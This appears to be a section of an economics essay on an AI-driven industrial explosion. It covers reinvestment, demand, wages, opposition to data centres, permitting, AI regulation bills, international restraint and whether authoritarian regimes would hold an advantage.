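A country that spends more of its output on comfort could fall behind one that reinvests it in growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two hypothetical countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, and by the same arithmetic it produces seven times as much after five. Binder expects similar pressure on firms competing for customers.

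If growth is accelerating, a lead can also widen by itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the leading country in AI could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output, but only if it tried hard to.

Countries have not behaved this way so far. China has invested more than 40 percent of its output for most of the past two decades, while the United States has invested about a fifth and made little attempt to catch up. No large country has kept investment much above 45 percent of output for long. Binder's figure of 0.32 would require investing nearly 60 percent of output, including replacements, if equipment wears out at 7 percent a year.

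This is weaker evidence than it looks, because extra American factories would have lacked workers and earned poor returns. Companies that expect large returns already behave more as Binder predicts. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent well over half of the cash from their operations on equipment and buildings, largely for AI. They were afraid of falling behind each other, as Binder's argument assumes. They could still stop if the returns were disappointing.

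Competition would therefore probably push reinvestment well above a fifth. Reinvesting nearly everything is much less likely, because governments would have to persuade people to live modestly despite having enormously productive factories.

### Who would buy the output?

A common objection is that people who lose their wages cannot buy what the robots make. Factories would fill with unsold goods, and their owners would stop building more.

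Output can still be sold after machines replace workers, because the income from it goes to owners, who can spend or invest it. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Machines then replace all the workers and output rises to 200, all of which goes to owners as income. If they spend 40 on themselves and 160 on new factories, everything sells. If they want only 100 worth of factories, goods worth 60 have no buyer and production falls. Goods therefore go unsold when owners neither spend nor invest some of their income, and nobody borrows or taxes that money to spend it instead.

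Three kinds of buyer could replace wage earners, each under different conditions:

- **Owners** could buy the goods themselves. They would need either very large appetites or very wide ownership. Binder mentions custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care as things people would want once production was cheap, but most of the people who lack them own few shares in robot factories.
- **Governments** could tax the owners and spend the money, or give it to everyone else. They would have to be able to collect the tax even though owners could move abroad, and they would have to want to. They might also buy weapons.
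- **Other factories** could buy the machines. The von Neumann growth rate already assumes an economy that sells nothing to consumers. The owners would have to expect a use for the machines later, or want wealth and power for their own sake.

The third reply is the most important for physical growth, because a robot economy mostly makes equipment for itself. It is also the most vulnerable to a loss of confidence, because an owner who stops believing that anyone will ever want the final products has no commercial reason to build another steelworks.

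In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell also considered a collapse in demand unlikely. At the start of a build-out, demand would probably exceed supply. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and might draw more people into factories for a while.

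### Wages could rise or fall

Wages might not disappear. In most of Trammell and Korinek's models, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but a tiny share of a huge output can still provide good wages. If output grew a hundredfold and labour's share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent, the average wage would be two-thirds higher.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the immigrants have the same skills as the existing workers, wages return to their original level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, total wages for the existing workers rise, although workers in some occupations lose. In this comparison, wages grow quickly as long as there is something, however small, that people do better relative to machines.

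Two things could reverse this. First, more efficient robots could draw equipment away from human workers. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if owners of equipment receive 35 percent of the income in the part of the economy where people work, wages rise only if the technology people use improves at least 54 percent as fast as the robots do. If robots became 10 percent more efficient each year, that technology would have to improve by more than 5.4 percent a year, well above the usual 2 percent.

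The second is land. If robots can do everything people can, they compete with people for a fixed amount of land and other natural resources, which can lower wages. But wages fall only if robots are almost perfect substitutes for people. When natural resources earn 5 percent of income and only machines improve, wages still rise unless the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20. Current estimates are below 1, though full automation would presumably raise it a lot.

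Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which wages rise while machines take over most tasks and then fall as machines take over the last ones. Korinek suggests that people might still pay other people for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services.

The demand objection is still not a good reason to expect slow physical growth. Falling wages would matter more for who benefits than for how fast output grows, and people who expected to lose their incomes would have a strong reason to vote against allowing the robots.

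### Voters, permits and proposed limits on AI

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres, which AI needs, in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

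According to Ballotpedia, one of the measures, in Janesville, Wisconsin, would require voters' approval for any project costing more than $450 million on the undeveloped parts of an old General Motors site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that voters in Monterey Park, California, chose in June by 86 percent to 14 to ban all data centres, including at least one that was almost ready to build. Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*, found that local opposition was disrupting the plans of some of the world's richest companies.

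A company that loses one of these votes can usually build in another town, so they have probably moved more construction than they have prevented. But data centres are among the cleaner facilities an industrial explosion would need. Doubling the physical economy would mean building roughly as many new mines, smelters, factories and power plants as already exist, and many more people would live near one.

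Permits for power and mining are already slow. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. S&P Global estimated in 2024 that an American mine takes an average of 29 years from discovery to production, although exploration, lawsuits and raising money account for much of that.

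A company can wait for a permit without buying any machines, so the wait costs less than a construction delay. The number of permits matters more. If a country has 1,000 plants and approves 100 new ones a year, the number of plants takes ten years to double and another twenty to double again, however quickly robots can build. Permits limit growth in the same way as the parts that a nearly self-sufficient factory has to buy from outside. This limit is a political choice, because governments could issue far more permits if they wanted to, and AI could do much of the paperwork.

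Governments could also restrict the AI that runs the factories. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. None is law, and they mainly cover AI models, not robots or factories. Forethought expects strong economic pressure towards full automation but accepts that people may choose not to automate all physical work.

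### Is one permissive country enough?

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but doubts it could stop one, because someone would permit it. If one American state banned the robots, they would be used in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have far more industry. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and there would always be rewards for defecting.

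That is persuasive about American states, which cannot easily keep out each other's goods, but less so about a small country. Suppose a small country starts with 1 percent of the world's industry, and industry elsewhere does not grow. Growing at 0.59 a year, it would match the rest of the world in just under eight years, and at 0.32 in about fourteen. Other countries would have that long to cut off its supplies, or to change their minds and join in.

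Supplies from abroad would be a weakness at first, because no country makes every machine it uses. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has kept it from selling them to China since 2019. Such controls become less effective as the target country learns to make its own equipment, which capable AI would help it to do. An AI model is also much easier to steal than a chip industry, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that authoritarian states would not have to develop AGI themselves, since they could acquire and modify systems from elsewhere.

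States have sometimes given up powerful technology. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. An agreement on automated industry would be easier to monitor than one on AI software, because mines and power plants are visible from satellites. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and let countries make binding commitments, though they could also use such commitments to coerce each other.

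Restrictions are difficult because the most influential governments want to win the race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that the American government's AI Action Plan calls it imperative to beat other countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that dropping rules for speed is self-defeating because it removes the means of keeping AGI under human control. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office, but such an agreement would fall far short of limiting automated factories.

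### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

On the Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill argue that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a government can hold down consumption to reinvest more, and ignore environmental rules and local objections. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian regimes could lose the race to AGI but still come to dominate industry.

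A modest difference in saving could be enough for an authoritarian country to catch up with a democracy that started earlier. Suppose each economy would grow at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year if it reinvested all its output. A democracy that starts two years early and reinvests half its output is 2.2 times as large as its authoritarian rival when the rival begins. If the rival reinvests 70 percent, it catches up in five years.

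Some historical evidence supports this. *Regimes and Industrialization* (Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen, 2020) compared most of the world's countries over 200 years, using measures such as energy consumption and steel production. It concluded that industrialization is one of the few areas where autocracies may do significantly better than democracies. But industrializing countries mostly copied machines that others had invented and moved farm workers into factories, while an automated economy would not need those workers.

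Autocracies also differ greatly from each other. In a study described by the Harris School of Public Policy, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu distinguish autocracies where a party or term limits constrain the leader from those where one person rules by decree. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was about 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.3 percent in the constrained autocracies and 1.4 percent under personal rule. Binder argues that full automation would end governments' dependence on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which could make personal rule more common.

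Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom* accepts that some authoritarian states can innovate but denies that they do it better than democracies. It notes that democracies still have leading universities and companies and were the first to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Which system innovates better matters more if faster growth depends on better machine designs than if copying existing designs is enough.

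Democracies can also divert much of their output when voters see a threat. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent nearly 40 percent of its output on the military and still held elections on schedule.
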